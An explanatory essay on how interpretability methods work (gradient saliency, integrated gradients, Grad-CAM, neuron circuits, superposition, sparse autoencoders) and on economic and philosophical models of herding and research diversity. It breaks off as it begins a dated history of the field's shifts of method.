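# Why interpretability researchers crowd onto one method, and how the field moves on

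## Saliency maps, neurons and sparse dictionaries: how the three methods work

Interpretability is research that explains why a neural network behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. As a result, the builders of a model often cannot explain a particular output. The field's favoured method for finding explanations has changed several times. Researchers first drew heat maps over a network's inputs, then studied its individual neurons, then used large learned dictionaries to break down its activity, and in 2026 some of them went back to neurons. Readers need some idea of what each method computes to judge whether researchers changed methods because of the evidence or because others were doing so.

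*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares explanation methods on a set of pictures that includes a photograph of a junco, a small North American sparrow. Suppose an image classifier gives its highest score for this photograph to a bird class. Why did it label the picture a bird?

A saliency method would return a second picture of the same size, highlighting the pixels that most affect the bird score, perhaps those around the head and bill. Someone who studies neurons would return a list of internal units that were active on the photograph, a description of what usually activates each one (such as feather texture or beak-like shapes), and the connections that carry their activity to the bird score. A sparse dictionary would return a strength for each of its many thousands of entries, perhaps 2 for "feathers", 1 for "beak" and zero for all the others.

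All three methods start with a neural network that classifies a photograph. The photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a simple non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these sums and applies the function, and its output is called its activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. The last layer produces one score per class. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images in the 2010s, each neuron repeats its computation at every position in the picture, producing a grid of activations called a feature map.

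### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, in which the score for a class is just a weighted sum of pixel values. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates the score $S_c$ for class $c$:

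$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. It has three entries for each pixel, and the largest absolute value among them sets that pixel's brightness in the map. Computing $w$ requires a single backward pass, the same operation used in training, so a map takes very little compute.

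The map measures how much the bird score would change if a pixel changed very slightly, which can differ a lot from how much that pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone moved the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen when a network is already very sure that an image shows a bird.

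Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the way from an uninformative reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$. For images the usual reference is an all-black picture. (The paper calls it a "baseline", a word that elsewhere in the field means a simpler competing method.) The attribution to input $i$ of a network $F$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

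In the one-variable example, with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, the factor in front is 2, and $x$ gets an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 intermediate images that gradually brighten from black to the photograph.

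The formula is exact, but it does not justify the user's choice of reference or path. Because the first factor is $x_i - x'_i$, any black pixel gets zero attribution against a black reference, whatever its role, so the pupil of the junco's eye would vanish from the explanation. The path matters too. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a rival rule from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, but they proved that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later mathematicians have derived the same method from other axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, however, that each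 of these proofs fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser level, using the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still record position but respond to things like object parts. The method computes the gradient of the bird score with respect to every cell of every feature map, then averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map. It sums the maps using those weights and applies a ReLU, which removes regions that count against "bird". It then stretches the resulting heat map over the photograph. For two of the networks in the paper, the heat map is only 14 by 14 cells before stretching.

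Such a map separates classes well. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog, whereas some pixel-level methods produce nearly the same image for both. But it shows less detail, and Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that it can highlight the cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

None of these methods shows what happens between the input and the score. A highlighted patch over the bill marks the influential pixels, but it doesn't show whether the network represents anything like "bill" or how later layers use such a representation.

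### Neurons and circuits

To learn what is inside a network, a researcher can pick one neuron and look for what activates it. A simple way is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top fifty all show beaks, "beak detector" is a reasonable first guess, but the neuron could be responding to the heads, feathers or branches that appear with the beaks.

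Feature visualisation attacks that ambiguity by building an image from scratch. The program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, and changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, over and over. Simonyan and colleagues used this procedure for whole classes, searching for the image that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

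where the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit. Replacing $S_c$ with a neuron's activation gives a picture of that neuron's preferred input. Everything in the result is there because it raised the activation, so the picture carries causal information that a pile of photographs lacks.

The article *Feature Visualization* (2017), which set out the technique in detail, shows, though, that unconstrained optimisation produces images full of high-frequency noise that excite the neuron strongly but show nothing recognisable. Researchers have to add constraints, such as penalising rapid variation between neighbouring pixels, shifting and rotating the image at random between steps so that fragile patterns disappear, or forcing the image to resemble real photographs. Stronger constraints make the picture look more natural, but they also make it harder to know whether a detail such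 as a beak came from the neuron or from the constraint.

A single synthetic image can also mislead by showing only one facet of what a neuron responds to. One unit in the same article seemed from its image to detect the tops of dogs' heads, with both eyes visible. When the program had to generate several different images, some had no eyes, but all showed fur texture. The dataset examples supported this interpretation, and one of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Researchers therefore check synthetic and real images against each other.

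*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) went beyond describing individual neurons and sought to explain them by following the weights between them. It defined a circuit as a sub-network consisting of a set of features and the weights that join them. A feature is a property of the input to which a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds. The clearest example is a neuron that responds to curves. Its input from an earlier, cruder curve detector passes through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, and the positive weights lie along a curve. The later neuron therefore becomes active when small curve fragments line up, and fragments in the opposite orientation suppress it. A car detector in the same network gets positive input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part.

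Someone who understands a circuit of this kind should be able to predict what happens when they edit a weight. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using their description of it, and compared its behaviour with that of the original. For the junco, the ideal result would be a chain from edges to barbs to feathers to "bird", with every link readable in the weights.

The method assumes that neurons are sensible units to describe, that a person's label fits the whole range of a neuron's activity and not just its peaks, and that the many small weights the researcher leaves out of the diagram have little combined effect. It also takes a lot of labour.

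### Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit

The first of those assumptions fails for some neurons. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, though these share no subtle property. Synthetic images made to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

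Polysemantic neurons cause the most trouble when researchers study circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and researchers can't distinguish them by looking at the weight alone.

The leading explanation for years has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network could therefore give many more than $n$ features their own directions, but the features would interfere with one another, so that when one is active, others seem slightly active too. If each feature is rarely active, two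 are seldom active at once, and the ReLU can filter out the small errors.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a tiny network. They trained it to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

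Each neuron is an axis, so with five feature directions and two axes, most of the directions cannot lie along an axis. Each neuron then responds partly to several features and looks polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the mismatch by noting that the architecture sets the coordinate axes, while training determines the feature directions. On this view, someone who reads neurons one by one sees mixtures of features, and the individual features are combinations of neurons that nobody has thought to examine.

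Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also draws this distinction. Bricken and colleagues worked out a case of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and sees four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features.

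### Sparse dictionaries

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the hidden directions. They try to do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent matches one concept.

The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every latent:

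$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of encoder weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets, and each $d_i$ is a vector of length one, the direction that belongs to latent $i$. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, averaged over a very large number of activation vectors,

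$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high $\lambda$ gives reconstructions that use few latents but lose information, while a low $\lambda$ gives accurate reconstructions that use too many latents to interpret.

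To see the arithmetic, suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activation vector on one patch of the junco photograph is $x = (2.31, 0.95)$. The dictionary's five entries form a pentagon, like the five features in the toy model. For simplicity, let each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, set $b_d$ to zero, and subtract 0.5 from every match before the ReLU.

| Latent | Direction | Match with $x$ | Strength after offset and ReLU |
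| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| feathers | (1, 0) | 2.31 | 1.81 |
| beak | (0.31, 0.95) | 1.62 | 1.12 |
| wheels | (−0.81, 0.59) | −1.31 | 0 |
| printed text | (−0.81, −0.59) | −2.43 | 0 |
| water | (0.31, −0.95) | −0.19 | 0 |

Only two latents are nonzero. The decoder adds 1.81 times the first direction to 1.12 times the second and gets about (2.15, 1.06), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.29, so the loss is 0.33.

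Strengths of exactly 2 for feathers and 1 for beak rebuild $x$ perfectly, with a loss of 0.30. Strengths of 3.62 for feathers and 1.62 for wheels also rebuild it perfectly, but their larger penalty rules them out by raising the loss to 0.52. This example slightly overstates how much the penalty matters. In two dimensions, almost any pair of directions can reach any point if negative strengths are allowed, but in a layer with hundreds of neurons, most wrong pairs would leave a large error. The penalty also makes this kind of SAE tend to underestimate how active its latents are. Strengths slightly below 2 and 1 would give an even lower loss, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise.

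Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. For example, BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

Training an SAE produces numbered directions, and somebody added the names in the table's first column afterwards. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the pieces of text or image that activate it most and looking for a common theme. They label neurons the same way, with the same risk that the label fits only the strongest activations.

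The SAE method assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. It also assumes that a dictionary with low error and high sparsity will correspond to the features the model actually uses, a premise that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The loss doesn't test this second assumption, because it is computed from one layer's activations and includes no information about what later layers do with them. To find out whether the "beak" latent matters to the bird score, a researcher has to change its strength and watch the output. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. A bigger one may split "beak" into several kinds of beak, and the loss doesn't show which version the network uses.

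### Transcoders, probes, attention maps and steering

A transcoder, another tool that often comes up alongside these, resembles an SAE but learns to predict a layer's *output* from that layer's *input*, again through a few active latents. It replaces a step of computation rather than rewriting a single state, as an SAE does, so researchers can more easily trace how latents in one layer feed those in the next. They have to trust that the transcoder computes its output the same way as the layer it replaces.

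A probe is a small supervised classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. For the junco, the researcher would label pictures with and without beaks and fit a logistic regression to the activations from one layer. Unlike an SAE, a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the layer, but Barez and colleagues stress that showing the network uses it requires an intervention.

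Attention maps exist only for networks with an attention mechanism, such as transformers, the design behind modern language models. At each attention step, the network assigns every word or image patch a set of weights that determine how much information it draws from each of the others. An attention map displays these weights. Reading it as an explanation assumes that the weights reflect each input's influence on the output, but information also travels by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection about an older type of network, in which a memory cell and a recurrent state also carry information.

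Steering changes the model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE latent or the average difference in activations between two sets of inputs. If adding the "beak" direction to the model's activations on a picture of a teapot raises the bird score, the direction has some causal effect on that score. The researcher still has to assume that $d$ represents one concept and little else, and that a change large enough to affect the output has not produced activations that would never occur on a real photograph.

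## Formal models of herding and of useful disagreement among researchers

A whole field can move to one method because the evidence supports it. For example, after repeated studies showed that a bacterium causes peptic ulcers, doctors began treating ulcers with antibiotics. Convergence is justified when the evidence is good enough that people would make the same choice if they looked at it on their own. Herding means choosing a method because others chose it, beyond what one's own evidence supports. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives everyday examples, including academics who pick a topic because it is "hot" and diners who pick the more popular restaurant.

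Herding on a method and choosing it for its results look the same on a chart of papers per year. The difference is whether researchers would still have chosen the method if they had known all the results but not how many colleagues were using it. Nobody can run that experiment on a real field, so anyone studying the question needs indirect evidence. The dates when researchers adopted the method are probably the most useful evidence. If most of them adopted it before anyone had compared it with a simpler one, the comparison cannot be why they adopted it. Researchers' private results also help. A researcher who got poor results with a method, and kept using it only because everyone else seemed to succeed, was herding.

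If groups that have little contact with each other have access to the same evidence but settle on different practices, something other than the evidence explains the difference. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of tonsillectomy. In 1938, surgeons in some English regions removed tonsils at half the national rate, and in others at three times that rate. The only explanation anyone could find was that medical opinion varied from place to place.

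### Information cascades

Perfectly rational people can herd, because other people's choices are evidence. Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Bikhchandani and colleagues independently the same year. Bikhchandani's group called it an informational cascade, in which a person's own evidence no longer affects what they choose.

Suppose researchers choose one after another between methods A and B, say sparse autoencoders and probes. One is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Every researcher has some private evidence, perhaps from a week of trying both, and it points to the better method 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers chose but not what evidence they had. Anyone who finds the two methods equally likely to be better flips a coin.

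The first researcher follows their own evidence, so everyone can infer that evidence from their choice. If the second researcher's evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the second researcher flips a coin.

Now suppose the first two both chose A. Either both had evidence for A, or only the first did and the coin came up A. The probability of seeing two choices of A is

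$$0.7 \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 \times 0.3) = 0.595$$

if A is better, and

$$0.3 \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.195$$

if B is better. The odds are therefore about 3 to 1 for A. If the third researcher's evidence points to B, it shifts those odds by a factor of 3/7, to about 1.3 to 1, which is still a 57% chance that A is better. So the third researcher picks A whatever their evidence. The fourth can work this out, learns nothing from the third's choice, faces the same odds and also picks A. So does everyone after that.

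If the first two choose differently, which happens 21% of the time, their choices cancel and the third researcher starts afresh. The chance that no cascade has begun after six people is $0.21^3$, or less than 1%. The share of cascades that settle on the worse method is

$$\frac{0.195}{0.195 + 0.595} \approx 24.7\%$$

A researcher working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching the others barely improves on that. If ten researchers pooled their private evidence and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 10% of the time, and a hundred would be wrong less than once in 10,000. But a thousand researchers in a cascade know hardly more than the first two did. Three decades later, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, still singled out cascades as the case in which learning stops completely.

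Banerjee illustrates the waste with a choice between two restaurants. A hundred people arrive in turn, and what they know beforehand slightly favours restaurant A, by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one whose evidence favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's evidence cancels the first's, leaving only A's slight initial advantage, so the second person also chooses A, as do the other 98. If the second person had followed their own evidence, everyone after them would have gone to B. Copying is sensible for the individual but harms everyone behind them, an effect Banerjee calls the herd externality. He shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

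A cascade breaks easily because it rests on so little evidence. The odds for A stay at about 3 to 1 however many people follow the first two. Suppose someone then publishes a test that favours B, and such tests are right only 60% of the time, which is less reliable than any single researcher's private evidence. The odds for A fall to about 2 to 1. A newcomer whose own evidence points to B now thinks B is slightly more likely to be better, and chooses it. Choices again reveal researchers' private evidence, and if the next researcher's evidence also points to B, a new cascade starts on B. The crowd ends up on B 62% of the time if B is better, and 11% of the time if the test was misleading. Any public test with an accuracy above 57% could have ended the original cascade.

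Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much a little public evidence helps. When private evidence is right 75% of the time, about 81% of cascades settle on the better option. That rises to 86% if one extra piece of equally good evidence becomes public for every 1,000 people on average, and to 98% with ten pieces. But the same fragility can also make cascades reverse for no good reason. In another of their examples, the better option has a 5% chance of changing after the hundredth person, and nobody can see whether it has. The crowd then switches more than 9% of the time, so many of the switches happen when the better option hasn't changed.

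In the model, the first researcher also has great influence. Suppose the first researcher's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The second researcher defers to the first, as does everyone after, so the whole field relies on one person's evidence and is wrong 29% of the time. If the first researcher's evidence were right only 69% of the time, the second would follow their own evidence. The third would then have two independent choices to learn from, so everyone from the third researcher on would be better off. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought this applied to science, since few people can check the evidence for every major theory, and expected a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

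The simple herding model only partly fits a research field. Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for cases where people act in sequence, watch what others do rather than hear their reasons, and gain nothing from conforming itself. Researchers, however, publish their reasons. In a version of the model where later people can see the earlier evidence as well as the choices, a long enough run of contrary results eventually changes what the crowd chooses. The simple model is still relevant because some evidence stays private. Someone who tries a popular method for a month, gets nowhere and moves on may never write it up, so newcomers see that others adopted the method but not that it disappointed some of them.

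Economists have also objected that cascades depend on all-or-nothing choices. If people can choose how much to invest, the amount reveals how confident they are, and the herd disappears. For example, a researcher who spends a tenth of their time on a method shows colleagues a level of confidence that a yes-or-no choice would hide. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that this objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that investors move in a fixed order. Researchers can usually choose when to commit, so this reply applies to them to some extent.

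The more serious difficulty is that people also conform for other reasons. A method is more useful when others have already written the software for it, and a young researcher may copy a senior one to look competent. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people are rewarded for conforming or penalized for deviating, a crowd becomes harder to shift as it grows, whereas a cascade is as easy to break with a million followers as with two. So if researchers abandon a popular method after one modest negative result, a cascade is a plausible explanation for its popularity. If they keep using it despite strong negative results, shared tools, jobs and reputations are more likely explanations.

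### How many people should work on the second-best method?

Even if nobody herds, and everyone has studied the evidence and agrees that method A is more promising than method B, it would be a mistake for all of them to work on A. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography gives an individual a better chance than guesswork and model-building, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure. A community that cared only about finding it would have had some of its members build models.

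The reason is diminishing returns. Suppose 100 researchers can work on either method, and the chances that A and B succeed with $n$ people on A are

$$P_A = 0.6\,(1 - e^{-n/20}), \qquad P_B = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-(100-n)/20})$$

Method A's chance of success can never exceed 60%, and method B's can never exceed 30%, however many people join. Fourteen people are enough to bring either method to half its limit. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is $1 - (1 - P_A)(1 - P_B)$.

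| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 90 | 10 | 64.1% |
| 80 | 20 | 66.7% |
| 72 | 28 | 67.8% |
| 62 | 38 | 68.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 67.4% |

The hundredth person on A raises the chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points. The same person, as the first to work on B, would raise it by about 0.6 points, almost thirty times as much. The best split is at

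$$n = 50 + 10 \ln\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 62.5$$

The fraction compares how useful the two methods are at full strength. One method's success matters only if the other fails, which happens at least 70% of the time for B and at least 40% for A. Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods could not both succeed. Every success then counts in full, so the fraction becomes 0.6/0.3 and the best split is about 57 to 43.

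The curve is very flat near the top. Anything from an even split to 80 people on A is less than two percentage points below the maximum, and the first ten people on B bring more than half of the possible gain. In this model, a large majority on one method therefore does little harm unless almost nobody is left on the other.

Would anyone volunteer for the minority? Kitcher's surprising answer is that ambition can do the job. Imagine researchers who care only about winning a prize, which the people working on a successful method are equally likely to win. With all 100 on A, each has a 0.6% chance. The first to switch to B would have a 1.5% chance, so somebody switches, and people keep switching until the chances are equal. With 72 on A and 28 on B, everyone has about a 0.81% chance and nobody gains by moving. Selfish researchers thus get a success rate of 67.8%, within half a point of the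 best possible, while high-minded ones who each back the more promising method get 59.6%. (With independent methods this assumes a separate prize for each success. Kitcher did not need that assumption, since in his version only one method can succeed.)

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why science gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that the rule spreads researchers across rival programmes in a way that benefits society. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that his account omits how news of a discovery travels through a community, which can put some discoverers at a disadvantage.

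The figures also assume that everyone knows the success curves, is equally talented and can switch methods without loss. Above all, they assume that people can recognise success. Kitcher treats any answer a method delivers as plainly right or wrong, but interpretability often lacks a check for this, and a sparse autoencoder's low training loss does not provide one. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that science in general has a related problem, because the case for rewarding only the first discoverer assumes that findings replicate, while the rule itself discourages people from checking whether they do.

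Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve almost nothing. Suppose A and B have the same ceilings as before, but each needs 30 people to reach its ceiling. Thirty or more on each would give a 72% chance of success. If all 100 start on A, though, they stay there, because anyone who switched to B alone would have about a sixth of their current chance of a prize. Under Kitcher's formula, it takes a group of eight moving together to make the switch worthwhile. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team. By this reasoning, individuals, however ambitious, will find it hard to sustain a method that needs expensive infrastructure before it yields anything.

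### Communication and temporary disagreement

Real researchers have to learn how promising a method is by working on it, so it matters who hears about whose results. Kitcher's model leaves this out by assuming that they know from the start. Zollman explored this learning process in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In his opening example, four medical researchers have an old treatment that they all understand and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. Both get mildly discouraging results, which would occur 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% of the time if it were worse.

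After they share these results, the four estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so nobody works on the new one and they never get more evidence about it. If the new treatment is better, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's result, their estimate would have been about 0.56, and they would have run another experiment.

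Unlike people in a cascade, these researchers see the actual data and weigh it correctly. Publishing every result would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of failure, because a method nobody uses produces no results.

Zollman then simulated small groups in which each member hears only from certain others. He compared a ring, where everyone hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, which adds one member connected to everybody, and a complete network, where everybody hears from everybody. Across 10,000 runs of each, the ring was the most likely to settle on the better option and the complete network the least likely, though the complete network was much faster. When he tried every possible network of up to six members, groups with fewer links were again more reliable but slower. A run of unlucky results in a sparse network discourages only a few people, and the rest carry on long enough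 for better data to come in.

The history of ulcer research shows how such a failure can happen. Researchers had reported bacteria in the stomach since the nineteenth century. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination. The study was careful, but it reached the wrong conclusion using a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. It was widely read, and most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis. Robin Warren did not see the bacterium until 1979, and he and Barry Marshall needed several more years and some replications to persuade their colleagues.

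Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, show that advising scientists to talk to each other less would be a mistake in most cases. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which take about a million trials to tell apart with any confidence, whereas a hundred are enough for 0.5 and 0.6. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with success rates for the better option from 0.501 to 0.7, up to 6,000 trials per round, and groups of 4 to 100. The advantage of sparse networks, which they call the Zollman effect, appeared only with few researchers, small batches of data and nearly equal options. In all other cases, cutting links slowed learning. They put this more strongly in the preprint, where they called less communication a "robustly poor recommendation".

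Zollman's result also depends on the structure of his model. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed how the model represents success, interaction and the choice between theories, and found that the effect of connectedness varied markedly with the conditions. Zollman's result therefore shows that full communication can make a group drop a good method too early, but the size of this effect in any real field is unknown. A field with a few groups, costly experiments and closely matched methods would be the most likely place to find it.

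Zollman's argument holds up better on what the sparse network provides, which philosophers call transient diversity. Researchers disagree for long enough to test each option properly, and then they agree. In a later version of his model, Zollman got the same effect by giving the researchers strong initial opinions, which protected them from a few unlucky results even when they all saw each other's results. Mild confirmation bias or a little distrust between subgroups can also produce it in simulations. None of these is an attractive policy, because the disagreement can easily become permanent. When Zollman's researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

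A more promising way to maintain a variety of methods is for funders to give most of their money to the leading method and a smaller share to its rivals, much as a gambler might mostly play the slot machine that has paid best but sometimes try another. Funders can do this without restricting communication between researchers, and they can give rivals a larger share when the question is hard. If laboratories cannot easily change direction, long grants can keep a minority approach going. If reviewers disagree about which proposals are promising, funders can choose among the sound ones by lottery to avoid always funding the most familiar. Researchers who take the minority grants bear a career risk for everyone else's benefit, so a fair scheme would compensate them.

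Isolation can still be useful for a limited time. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams use different methods to make images of a black hole from the same observations, and kept the teams apart until they were ready to compare results. Their agreement counted as confirmation because no team could have copied another.

In all these network models, researchers choose from a fixed list of options, each with a fixed success rate. Real methods develop from earlier ones, so an approach that looks inferior today may lead to a better one that nobody has thought of yet. This is a reason to keep more variety than is optimal in the models. But if one decisive test can settle which method is better, the field should run it, since prolonging the disagreement would achieve little.

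### What a history of herding would look like

If cascades explain a field's changes of method, we would expect most researchers to adopt a new method soon after a few early successes, before anyone has run the comparisons that could show whether it works better than the alternatives. Early adoption alone is weak evidence of a cascade, because somebody has to use a method before there can be any evidence about it, and Kitcher's model recommends that a few researchers try methods that are unlikely to succeed. The proportion who adopt early is stronger evidence, since ten researchers out of a hundred trying an unproven method are exploring, but if ninety switch to it before the comparisons exist, something besides the evidence is probably influencing them.

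Cascades should also end abruptly, after news that seems minor given how many papers have already been written. If researchers had crowded onto a method because of good evidence, one modest negative result should change few minds. But a sudden reversal can also be ordinary learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a village in New Mexico where a hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it went from zero to 60% in two years, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers disliked the taste. They could hardly have found that out without growing it. To tell whether a reversal marks the end of a cascade, one would want to know whether the bad news was already available, or easy to get, while people were still joining.

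Finally, if researchers are herding, the choices of a few prominent early movers should influence others far more than their evidence warrants. This is hard to distinguish from prominent groups having better evidence, since they often have more staff, money and computing power. The best check is whether followers tested the method before building on it. Those who reran the founding experiments or compared the method with a simple alternative had their own reasons for joining, while those who cited the founding paper and went straight on to extend it were relying on the early movers' judgement.

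## The documentary record: from saliency maps to neurons to sparse dictionaries

Papers, posts and interviews have dates, so it is possible to check what researchers knew when they took up each method and who moved first. These were the main steps between 2013 and early 2025:

| Date | Step | Group | Networks studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec 2013 | Gradient saliency maps | Oxford | ImageNet classifiers |
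| 2016–17 | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients | Virginia Tech; Google | Mostly image classifiers |
| Nov 2017 | Feature visualisation in detail | Google | InceptionV1 |
| Mar 2020 | First Circuits article | OpenAI | InceptionV1 |
| Dec 2021 | Circuits work moves to language | Anthropic | Small transformers |
| Sept 2022 | Toy models of superposition | Anthropic | Tiny artificial networks |
| Autumn 2023 | Two SAE papers | Anthropic; a separate group | Small language models |
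| May 2024 | Golden Gate Claude | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| June 2024 | SAE with 16 million latents | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| Aug 2024 | Open collection of SAEs | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 |
| Mar 2025 | Attribution graphs | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Chris Olah, who moved from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, co-wrote work behind seven of the eleven rows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box, but acknowledges that he was at the same three companies as this history unfolded. If a few early researchers steered the field, Olah and his collaborators are the obvious candidates, so it matters how good their evidence was each time.

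Evidence that the old method has failed is only one reason researchers change methods. A new theory may suggest a better method, or someone may give a memorable demonstration. The networks researchers study may also change, making the old tools less useful.

### Saliency maps, 2013 to 2017

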